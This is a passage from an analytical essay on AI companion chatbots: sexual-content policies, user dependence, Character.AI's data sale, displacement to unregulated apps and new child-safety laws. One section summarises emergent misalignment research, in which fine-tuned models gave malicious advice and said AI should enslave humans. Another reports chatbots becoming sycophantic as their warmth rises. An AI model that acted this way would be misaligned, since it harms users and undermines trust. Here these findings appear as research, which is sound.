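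The states' objection gives less protection to users outside the United States. More than half of Character.AI's downloads came from developing economies, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), which draws on reporting by Rest of World. Anita Gurumurthy, director of the Indian organisation IT for Change, argued that Indian law should require companies to warn users before such a transfer so that they can delete their data.

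The states had also opposed Disney's deal, although it reportedly included no user chats. They feared that Disney would take Character.AI's technology and staff without taking on its legal responsibilities. According to Business Today, Disney planned to pay 66 of the company's employees a total of $60 million a year, three times its one-time payment for the licence. The two winning bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, while Character.AI estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Families with claims against the company may therefore have to compete with other creditors for too little money.

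### Why stricter rules can't take the conversations back

Replika could restore an old model, and Character.AI could close open-ended chat to minors within four weeks. These changes affected only future conversations. A 14-year-old who had told a chatbot about her self-harm in 2024 lost access to the character in 2025, but the record of what she had said still existed. If someone copies that record, the company can't be sure of recovering every copy.

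This is closer to the irreversibility that Walton requires of a slippery slope, since a company can usually undo a content rule but not a disclosure. Looser sexual rules can increase the damage because they invite people to write down fantasies that could be used to shame or blackmail them. But users may tell more dangerous secrets to a sympathetic, non-sexual character than to an erotic one, so a ban on erotica would not have prevented most of the disclosures about suicide or illness.

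Age checks can add to the sensitive data a company holds. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* quotes the October notice, which lists "declared and inferred ages" and health disclosures among the data Character.AI held. It also says the company used its data to check ages and to train its product. Age checks meant to protect children can therefore give the company another reason to analyse their private conversations.

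Deletion is the obvious remedy, and Character.AI reminded users in October that they could delete their accounts or export their data, but many former users probably never saw the reminder. Deleting a chat also may not remove what a model has already learned from it. Removing children's accounts from the sale does not by itself delete them from Character.AI's servers. Immediate deletion is not always right either, because the families and states suing the company may need the chats as evidence.

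The sale has not yet led to any known leak or misuse of these conversations, so for most users the harm is still a risk. A company could reduce that risk from the start by keeping chats for a short time or storing them only on the user's phone. But people want a companion to remember them, and Character.AI charged subscribers for better memory. A companion that forgets everything after a week may seem like a different companion to its user.

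## Did the loosenings produce the predicted harms?

At several companies that loosened their rules, children encountered sexual content and adults became painfully attached to chatbots. Both also happened at Character.AI, which banned pornography. Showing that a harm followed a loosening is therefore not enough to support the slippery-slope argument. The argument also needs a plausible way for the loosening to cause the harm, and some reason to think the harm would have been smaller if the company had refused to loosen its rules.

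### Minors and sexual content

The prediction about minors has the most support. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of harassment by Replika, some from self-described minors, rose around the time Luka introduced erotic selfies and fell after it restricted sexual features. Meta employees had predicted the exposure that testers later found on teenagers' accounts. ChatGPT's lapse with teenage accounts also followed a loosening, although OpenAI blamed a bug.

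A company that allows sexual content for adults depends on an age check or a separate set of filters to keep it from minors. When that protection fails, a minor gets whatever the chatbot would give an adult. Loosening therefore makes each mistake more harmful, even though it doesn't make the age check less accurate.

How much more harm permission does than a ban depends on how well the ban would have worked. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 minors pass as adults and ask a chatbot for a sexual scene. If the rules allow it, nearly all of them get one. If a ban stops 95% of requests, 5,000 get one, so permission makes the number about 20 times as large. If a ban stops only 40%, 60,000 get one, so permission less than doubles the number.

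Character.AI's ban may have been closer to the second kind. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, 237 adult Character.AI users donated 4,664 chat sessions, and 68.0% of them contained romantic or intimate roleplay. That category includes romance that broke no rule, and users who donate their chats may not be typical. But one user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of posts about compulsive use, described Character.AI as a source of porn.

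The looser rules at Meta and xAI probably increased minors' exposure to the content they allowed, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because neither has published before-and-after figures for minors' accounts.

### What the trials found about dependence

Most research on emotional dependence has little to do with sex. The research on Replika's filters measured what happened when a company took a companion away. Trials that give people a chatbot and follow them for weeks are a better test of whether it makes them dependent.

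Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at MIT. According to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team registered its main questions in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

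People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use, even allowing for their earlier scores. The regression coefficients were 0.10 for dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4. But the researchers assigned the voice and topic, not the time spent, so some people may have talked more because their month was going badly. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

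The randomized comparisons are less alarming. People assigned personal topics, which the researchers chose to resemble conversation with a companion, ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. The expressive voice also produced less dependence than text. These advantages shrank or disappeared among people who used ChatGPT more.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth directly. The team worked mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

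Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a model with one of five settings, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

The warm versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions, and interest in having an AI companion in future was nearly 6 points higher. People also found the warm versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth as the novelty wore off.

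Over four weeks, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than harming people directly.

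About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. With both a warm version and emotional topics, it was one more in every 11. These are changes in questionnaire answers over a month, not diagnoses. But because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the results are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can itself create attachment.

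The researchers did not vary sexual content. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, not far above where they placed the median model released in 2025. A friendly general assistant may therefore create much of this attachment even under a complete ban on erotica.

Smaller trials with companion apps found less harm and sometimes a benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but that measure did not separate good effects from bad ones.

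In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session for a week. On four of the seven days, they were also less lonely than a control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students. Loneliness fell over the semester both for students who had the app and for those who didn't, but it fell faster for those who had it. Companies can therefore design emotional support chatbots that help people, at least for a few weeks.

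All these trials involved little use. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, while Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day in 2026. The trials therefore can't rule out serious dependence among heavy users. Longer-term evidence is rare, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*.

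### What surveys of companion users add

Surveys can reach people who already use companions heavily, but they rarely separate cause from effect. *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it heavily. Overall, though, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to use it for companionship, so some of them may have been unhappy before they started.

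*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained more engaged with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the link. This fits the fear that chatbots replace human company.

The evidence is still weak. Nearly two-thirds of the participants did not return for the second survey, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can't recover what the missing people would have reported. The second survey also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who had become depressed might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot. The estimated indirect effects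 were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Other surveys suggest that companion chatbots help some lonely people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact. But among these users, those who depended on it more were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey that linked companion use to higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. Neither survey shows that chatbots caused these differences.

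*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from dying by suicide. No comparison group can show what would have happened to them without it, but if the app has even a small real effect on suicide, taking a companion away would do serious harm. The same review cites an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. That is a good reason to prefer human company where it is available, but it is less useful to people who have nobody to text.

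Users' accounts of benefit also call for some caution. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman said her companion's support helped her keep taking her medication. A man said his had helped him manage stress, and he stopped both his medication and his therapy, which a psychiatrist might not consider a good outcome.

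*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user already has. That would explain why surveys of different groups disagree, but the idea is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it.

### Whether sexual content makes the difference

None of these studies separates the effect of sexual content from the effects of romance, heavy use or earlier loneliness. None of the trials compared a sexual companion chatbot with an otherwise similar nonsexual one, and the surveys usually combine sex with romance or have no questions about sex.

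The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, came closer by asking directly about sexual use. It found that 7% used AI companions for sexual purposes. Over half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes were at risk of depression, almost double the rate among other men, but this figure doesn't separate sexual users from romantic ones. The organisations that published the findings also promote marriage, which doesn't make the data wrong but may influence their description of the technology as a threat to family formation.

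PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* reports that the effects were small. People in committed relationships were more likely than single people to use romantic chatbots, so loneliness from having no partner can't be the whole explanation. According to Futurism, Brian Willoughby, who led the study, acknowledged that the direction of the link is not established.

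*Frictionless Love* compared kinds of companion using 8,207 interactions described in Reddit posts. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from the text. They linked romantic partners to strong attachment in 15% of cases. Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). People who write about a coach may be more likely to mention their work and routines, which could bias the comparison. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that removing romance would remove the most disruptive uses.

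Compulsive sexual use does exist. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* found 23 posts about it, including one from someone who described developing a masturbation addiction through erotic chatbots. The researchers did not classify it as a separate type of addiction, and 23 posts can't show how common it is.

Sexual intimacy with a chatbot could also deepen dependence. According to a 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times, such intimacy requires no patience or compromise, so heavy users may lose the ability or desire to form close human relationships. The commentary also describes a benefit, which is that people can explore sexual questions with chatbots without feeling judged. Both effects are plausible, but the trials and surveys described here did not test either by comparing sexual with nonsexual companions.

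The prediction about dependence therefore has partial support. Emotional design can increase attachment, and some people who use companion chatbots become dependent on them. It is unknown whether allowing sexual content adds to this dependence.

### Worse sexual content

There is little evidence for the prediction that companies would allow worse content after a first loosening. Luka did progress from tolerating romance to advertising sexual selfies, but it later reversed course. OpenAI's models wrote forbidden scenes after training on explicit material, but the company never permitted those scenes. At xAI, the abuse of photographs began before the company released its erotic companion.

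Meta is the best candidate for a case where looser rules for adults led to looser rules for children, because its guidelines allowed romantic chat with children. But it isn't known whether those guidelines came after Meta loosened its rules for adults.

Users could still push a company towards worse content. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, found that some users thought the chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, while many thought they did not go far enough. A company that depends on users who want more for its income has a reason to keep loosening its rules.

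That demand also exists on platforms that ban erotica. In the Character.AI chats donated for *The Rise of AI Companions*, 30.7% of sessions contained "risky and dark roleplay" about illicit or taboo subjects, though much of this may have been harmless crime or horror fiction. A company that bans erotica therefore faces some of the same pressure. Character.AI added filters in 2026 despite users' complaints about them.

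### Training effects and other safety rules

Training a model to allow more sexual content could also make it follow other safety rules less reliably. The main reason to suspect this is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change in training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a narrow set of examples containing code with security flaws that the model did not disclose. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, although the examples had nothing to do with either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced and extended the result at OpenAI. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on harmful text such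 as bad medical advice.

Two findings suggest that training a model to write erotica may not cause similarly broad misbehaviour, even though it also teaches the model to produce text that earlier training discouraged. When Betley, Tan and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, the broad misbehaviour disappeared. An erotic story that an adult has requested looks more like this case than like insecure code added without the user's knowledge. In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) also reported that models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour as models trained on insecure code.

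Erotica might still cause emergent misalignment, since other experiments have produced it with fairly harmless material. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* used scatological text. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, counted 4.52% of coherent answers as misaligned with scatological text and 5.88% with unusual aesthetic preferences. It compares these with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code.

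*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment that was planned to start with sexually explicit text but tested profanity instead after problems arose. The model trained on profanity misbehaved differently from one trained on insecure code.

Even the misalignment rates should be interpreted with care because they depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Some tests also fail to distinguish bad intentions from a loss of ability. When the researchers compared 8 models fine-tuned on 13 sets of examples, models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways.

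None of the experiments above tested consensual adult erotica on its own. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model on consensual sexual scenes and another on nonsexual love stories of similar length and style, then comparing how the two respond to users who mention self-harm, violence or delusions. OpenAI's attempt to train models on erotica is the closest known case, but press reports described only forbidden sexual themes, not weaker handling of suicide or violence.

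There is better evidence that warmth makes chatbots more sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them when they should not. Kirk and colleagues found that their model was sycophantic 36.9% of the time at the coldest setting they tested and 88.6% at the warmest. An agreeable chatbot can be dangerous for someone who has stopped taking medication or has a delusion, whether or not it writes about sex. Loosening limits on emotional style may therefore affect other safety rules more than allowing erotica does.

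### Precedent and competition

Allowing erotica could also set a precedent inside a company, because managers who accepted that adults may choose it might use the same reason to relax rules on violence or self-harm. Internal documents could show this, but none of those made public do.

A common cause fits the known events better. A general wish for fewer refusals could explain why Meta loosened several rules together, and why OpenAI did the same, if the Raine family's allegation is right.

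Companies have also moved their rules on sexual or romantic content and their rules on self-harm in opposite directions. Luka described filters for self-harm while it was selling romance. OpenAI gave its ban on encouraging self-harm the highest rank in its rules while it was still planning to allow erotica. Later, OpenAI tightened its rules on romance for teenagers, and ChatGPT became less likely to offer a crisis hotline in Common Sense Media's tests.

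Competition could spread loosening from one company to another. Meta reportedly loosened its rules after its chatbot seemed boring beside its rivals' at Defcon. OpenAI announced its plan for erotica three months after xAI launched Ani. But Microsoft ruled out such products in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI later shelved its plan. Any pressure from xAI's example was not enough to make either company release such a product.

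Competition over warmth seems more general. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average rose by nearly one point a year. They suggest that developers may be training on users' immediate preferences, which favour warm models most before the novelty wears off. This could encourage companies across the industry to loosen their emotional rules gradually, even if none permitted erotica first.

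### Could the companies turn back?

Walton's version of the slippery-slope argument requires that turning back be very hard. Most of the companies did turn back, at least partly.

| Company | What it withdrew | Timing | Who kept the looser version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luka | Erotic roleplay in Replika | Almost two years after complaints of unwanted advances began | Users who joined before February 2023, after a gap of seven weeks |
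| Meta | Teenagers' access to AI characters | About nine months after press tests became public | Adults |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat for minors | About 13 months after the first wrongful-death lawsuit | Adults |
| X | Revealing images of real people made through Grok's account | About two weeks after use surged | Users of Grok's own app and website |

OpenAI stopped before it released adult mode, so it had no users to take it away from. The other companies acted after outsiders had complained, sued or published tests. People were exposed to harm in the meantime, which is a better argument for caution than the claim that companies cannot reverse themselves.

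Loosened rules also become harder to reverse as users grow attached. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, four weeks with a warm model increased people's interest in future AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. After the four weeks, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

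If commercial chatbots have a similar effect, more people will object to stricter rules the longer looser ones last. This is close to Volokh's idea that a first step can change attitudes. It may also explain why Luka restored erotic roleplay for existing customers, who had the most to lose, but not for new ones.

The exemptions show that a company can reverse a loosening for some users but not others. They protect existing relationships but also leave some of the original risk. The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that loosening is irreversible. It supports the narrower claim that delay makes reversal more painful and that users bear much of the burden.

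### Is permission to blame?

People who favour caution can say that the documented exposure of minors vindicates them. The companies that loosened their rules did not have reliable age checks, so the possibility that a better-run company might have kept children out hardly weakens this argument. If companies that permit such content are usually careless as well, a regulator has good reason to judge the permission and the carelessness together.

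They can also argue that the lack of research on sexual content is a reason to wait. Nobody has shown that erotic companions are safe for heavy users over several years. Companies hold the data and could run the trials, so it seems fair to ask them for evidence of safety before they expand access, especially when some users will be children.

Critics of the slippery-slope argument have a good answer, which is that poor age checks and design that rewards engagement explain the harms better than allowing adults sexual content does. Character.AI's ban did not prevent sexual conversations with minors or intense attachment. Kirk and colleagues increased attachment by changing only a chatbot's warmth. At Replika, unwanted advances sometimes served to sell subscriptions.

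On this account, a company that bans erotica may get credit for acting even though the ban leaves the main causes of harm in place. The ban also denies erotica to adults who asked for it.

The critics are more convincing about dependence. The measured effects there come from a chatbot's manner, and the clearest warning signs involve heavy use. The case for caution is stronger for minors than for adults. Better age checks would reduce minors' exposure to sexual content, but a child who gets past them is likely to find more of it on a service that allows it.

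A fair test of the critics' view would be a service that offered erotica only to verified adults who asked for it, with no rewards for daily use, messages urging users to return, or sexual advances that lead to a paywall. No company in these cases has offered one.

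## Do restrictions hold? Users who move elsewhere and rules that become law

Most of the companies that loosened their rules later tightened them again, at least for children. A tightened rule can still fail if a 15-year-old passes as an adult and keeps her access, if a teenager who loses access moves to a worse chatbot, or if a new owner drops the rule. A restriction should therefore affect the intended users, reduce total harm rather than only move it elsewhere, and last.

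Whether restrictions reach the users they are meant for depends mostly on age checks, and the little evidence about those checks is discouraging. OpenAI's system reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and Character.AI's error rate isn't public.

Total harm depends on how many people move and what they find. Suppose 100 teenagers lose a chatbot and 40 of them go to another service (the numbers are invented). If the new service does twice as much harm to each user, the total is 80% of what it was, so the restriction has helped. If it does three times as much, the total is 120% and the restriction has made things worse. If *m* is the share who move and *k* is how harmful the new service is compared with the old one, the restriction reduces harm when

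*m* × *k* < 1.

This leaves out a restriction's harm to users distressed at losing a companion and its benefit to children who never start using one.

### Where the users went

The evidence that Replika users moved elsewhere is mostly anecdotal. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, drew on forums with names such as Replika_uncensored, CharacterAIrunaways and CharacterAI_No_Filter. Complaints about filters and policies came from nine forums. Their names show that some users wanted to escape the filters, but not how many left. According to Replika's own figures, its number of subscribers doubled between March and July 2023, which suggests that there was no mass departure.

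There is better evidence that users left Character.AI for other apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) includes interviews with four developers of small chatbot apps. After Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He put his core users at roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

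These apps offered teenagers less protection than the one they had left. Many of the sites the reporters reviewed asked users only to tick a box about their age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users connect models stripped of their safety guardrails. Luong said that most chats were romantic or sexual and that users tended to be young, though he collected no data on their ages. Seewa AI told users their chats were encrypted, but Noé Campo, who runs the app alone from Paris, could read every conversation. In the inequality, *k* is probably well above 1 for a teenager who moves to such a site.

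But perhaps few users moved to these services. Luong claimed 100,000 users for OpenCharacter, and Seewa AI had nearly 400. Character.AI's monthly users fell by about 8 million between February 2025 and October 2026. Even if all of OpenCharacter's users had come from Character.AI, they would account for just over 1% of that loss, and some may have joined before the ban. Many more may have moved to larger uncensored services.

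The available traffic figures don't show whether users moved elsewhere. An analysis of 110 companion sites, cited by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, estimated that they received between 46 and 91 million visits a month from the UK, but a single estimate can't show growth. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month worldwide when the ban began. To measure displacement, researchers would need monthly figures for Character.AI and its competitors from before and after the ban, preferably broken down by age.

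Uncensored apps also depend on other companies, which can restrict them. Do and colleagues found that SpicyChat had lost its place in Apple's App Store, so iPhone users had to use its website, and that Janitor AI had lost access to an outside provider's service because of that provider's terms. App stores and model suppliers may therefore be able to limit users' movement to uncensored apps more quickly than a regulator can. They have less power over people who run a model on their own computer.

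Some people who leave a companion app don't move to another. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined teenagers' posts about Character.AI from before the ban. The teenagers most often wanted to cut down because they realised how much the app was harming their lives, and many moved away from it after they gained new social contact. Others left because they found it too censored, so they are more likely to have looked for a less restrictive app. But all of them chose to leave, and a ban also removes teenagers who want to stay.

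A Common Sense Media survey published in 2026 suggests that children still confide in chatbots despite restrictions on one app. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) reports that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 interacted with AI and that 37% had used chatbots to discuss feelings or personal problems. The organisation's 2025 survey covered companions and a different age group, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether use rose or fell.

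### What happened when US states restricted pornography

Researchers have measured how users move between sites much more closely for pornography than for companion chatbots. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of adult content to verify users' ages, and *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with such laws in force three years later. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked access in most of the other states with these laws. XVideos, a large Czech competitor, ignored them. Researchers could therefore study whether people who lost access to one site went to another.

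In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) compared Google searches in states that passed a law with a synthetic control, an estimate of what searches would have been without the law. They based this estimate on states that had not passed one, fitted to match earlier trends. The difference between actual and estimated searches is the law's apparent effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have been enough, because interest in a site might have changed anyway. The researchers published their main predictions and method in advance, then repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices and got similar results.

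| Search term | Change over three months, compared with the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

(A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so it gets round a block that applies to one state.)

The first two figures are percentages of different starting numbers, so they don't mean that almost everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. Searches are only a proxy for visits, although the preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), found that the two were strongly correlated for both sites. Google Trends doesn't separate users by age, so it can't show what children did.

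Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time spent on the sites using browsing records from 2022 to 2024. The records came from a changing panel of about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. They compared each device before and after its state lost Pornhub with devices in states that still had it. The company knew where panel members lived, so visits through a VPN still counted in the right state.

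For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the laws. Of the other 50, about 30 continued on the restricted sites, 10 moved to sites that had not complied, and 10 stopped. The restrictions ended about a fifth of the viewing that had been on complying sites, or a tenth of the total. Brown and colleagues inferred from the continued visits that people used VPNs for the 30 hours, but they did not observe VPN use directly.

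People did not move in noticeable numbers to obscure pornography sites outside the top 25. This is mildly reassuring about small companion apps, since it suggests that people who lose a major service do not always turn to obscure ones. But the pornography market had two large free alternatives that ignored the law, so few people had reason to look further.

The effect on minors is unknown. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might also bypass the block. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite. The panel also missed private browsing and consisted mostly of desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on phones. The study followed people for only about two months after each block, so it can't show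 whether the effects lasted longer than that.

### Why a companion is harder to replace than a video

Someone who loses access to Pornhub can find a similar video on XVideos within a minute. A companion chatbot is harder to replace because another app lacks its history with the user and the model that partly shapes its manner. People who have used the same companion for years may therefore be less likely to switch apps, but those who don't switch lose more than a viewer who gives up a video site. Some will try to switch anyway, as Soulmate's users did when they recreated their companions elsewhere.

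New users have no such history to lose. A 13-year-old looking for her first chatbot boyfriend can choose almost any app, so her decision is more like choosing a video site. If only one company is restricted, many of its existing users might therefore stay, but the restriction might do little to stop new users from starting elsewhere.

Users also get round the two restrictions differently. A VPN restores access to Pornhub because the block depends on location. Character.AI's ban depends on age, so minors can get round it by passing as adults. They then keep their character and old conversations, which makes this more attractive than starting again on another app. If companion users evade rules as pornography users do, undetected minors on the original service could matter more than those who leave. VPNs would matter too if a company applied a state's rules only to people who appeared to be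 there.

An hour on XVideos is probably about as harmful to a viewer as an hour on Pornhub. Companion services differ from each other much more, in how they handle suicide, privacy and users who say they are children. Even if only 10 of every 100 hours of use moved elsewhere, as in the pornography study, users could be seriously harmed on a site like those the Bureau's reporters found.

### From company policy to law

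Users may not know when a company has changed a voluntary limit. In *Technically Love*, a Replika user complained that the chatbot had stopped erotic roleplay, much as it had "a few years ago". If a law sets the limit, the company can't decide to drop it, though the law may still be poorly enforced.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026), it requires companion chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't obviously cover text-only erotic scenes. It also doesn't require companies to find out which users are minors,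 which gives careless companies a reason not to ask.

A second California law, SB 1119, deals with that weakness. It replaces the earlier duties towards minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Every operator must establish users' ages by specified methods or give all users the protections meant for children. By default, children can use the chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, as is the chatbot's long-term memory, with some exceptions for memory from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The limits address dependence while still allowing children to have a companion.

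A New York law, S9051B, will restrict how chatbots interact with minors from 1 January 2027. It covers most general chatbots as well as those sold as companions. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot talking to a minor may not produce sexually explicit material, claim a personal relationship, present itself as having emotions, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. It also may not use what the minor said about health or personal life in an earlier session. According to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026), companies must check ages and treat anyone they haven't confirmed to be an adult as a minor. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and courts can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data and any models trained on it.

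Colorado and Connecticut also have chatbot safety laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) mentions both states, along with California and New York, when it reports that the attorneys general worry about whether Character.AI's buyer would comply.

The California and New York duties would apply to the buyer, because they cover whoever offers the chatbot to people in those states. New York's definition also includes the beneficial owners of a business, so it may cover the investors behind a newly formed company such as Smirks and Pangs. But the buyer could reverse much of Character.AI's ban. In California it could readmit teenagers for two hours a day, the same limit Character.AI set in the weeks before the ban. In New York it could readmit them if the characters stopped acting as friends or lovers, which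 would leave little of the original product. The buyer would have more freedom in places without such a law.

The GUARD Act, the federal bill senators introduced just before Character.AI announced its ban, would come closer to making the ban permanent. It would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors, require them to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to knowingly give minors access to companions that produce sexual content. The bill would take effect only if Congress passed it, and in late October Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

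Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes that its online safety regulator can enforce. Since March 2026, the codes have required these services to keep sexually explicit material from children, and to check users' ages if they provide such material. The codes also cover content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but they deal with harmful content more than emotional attachment. A new owner serving Australians would have to follow the same codes.

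China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further on dependence than the Australian codes, prohibiting companies from designing a service to replace human contact or make people dependent. It also banned obscene content, required a guardian's consent for minors to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and required companies to identify suspected minors and move them to a restricted mode. The final rules may differ in detail, but neither a company nor its buyer can waive them.

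Governments can repeal or weaken all these laws. US state laws are especially uncertain because President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Small foreign apps may also ignore these laws, as XVideos did. A $25,000 fine is a serious threat to OpenAI, which has many users and a business to protect, but it may mean little to a developer abroad who earns $100 a month.

### Privacy

Age verification can give one company both a person's identity document and their sexual conversations, so a leak could connect their real name to their private fantasies. Users of small apps have good reason to worry, because Campo could read chats that his site described as encrypted.

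Better design can reduce this risk. New York requires companies to offer several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely only on government identification, and to delete the age data after use. In Louisiana, an intermediary can tell a pornography site that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. Pornhub stayed open there, but searches for it fell sharply, so many people seem to have disliked or distrusted even this check. California also lets a company avoid age checks by giving all users the protections meant for children.

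Another possibility is to check age once, when someone sets up a phone. The phone would then pass only the age information to websites. Brown and colleagues note that this could make VPNs less useful for getting round the rules, but it would not stop people from going to sites that ignore the rules.

Age prediction still requires analysing people's chats, so I think an anonymous age check by an outside service is better for adults who want sexual content, even though it is less convenient.

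### Free expression

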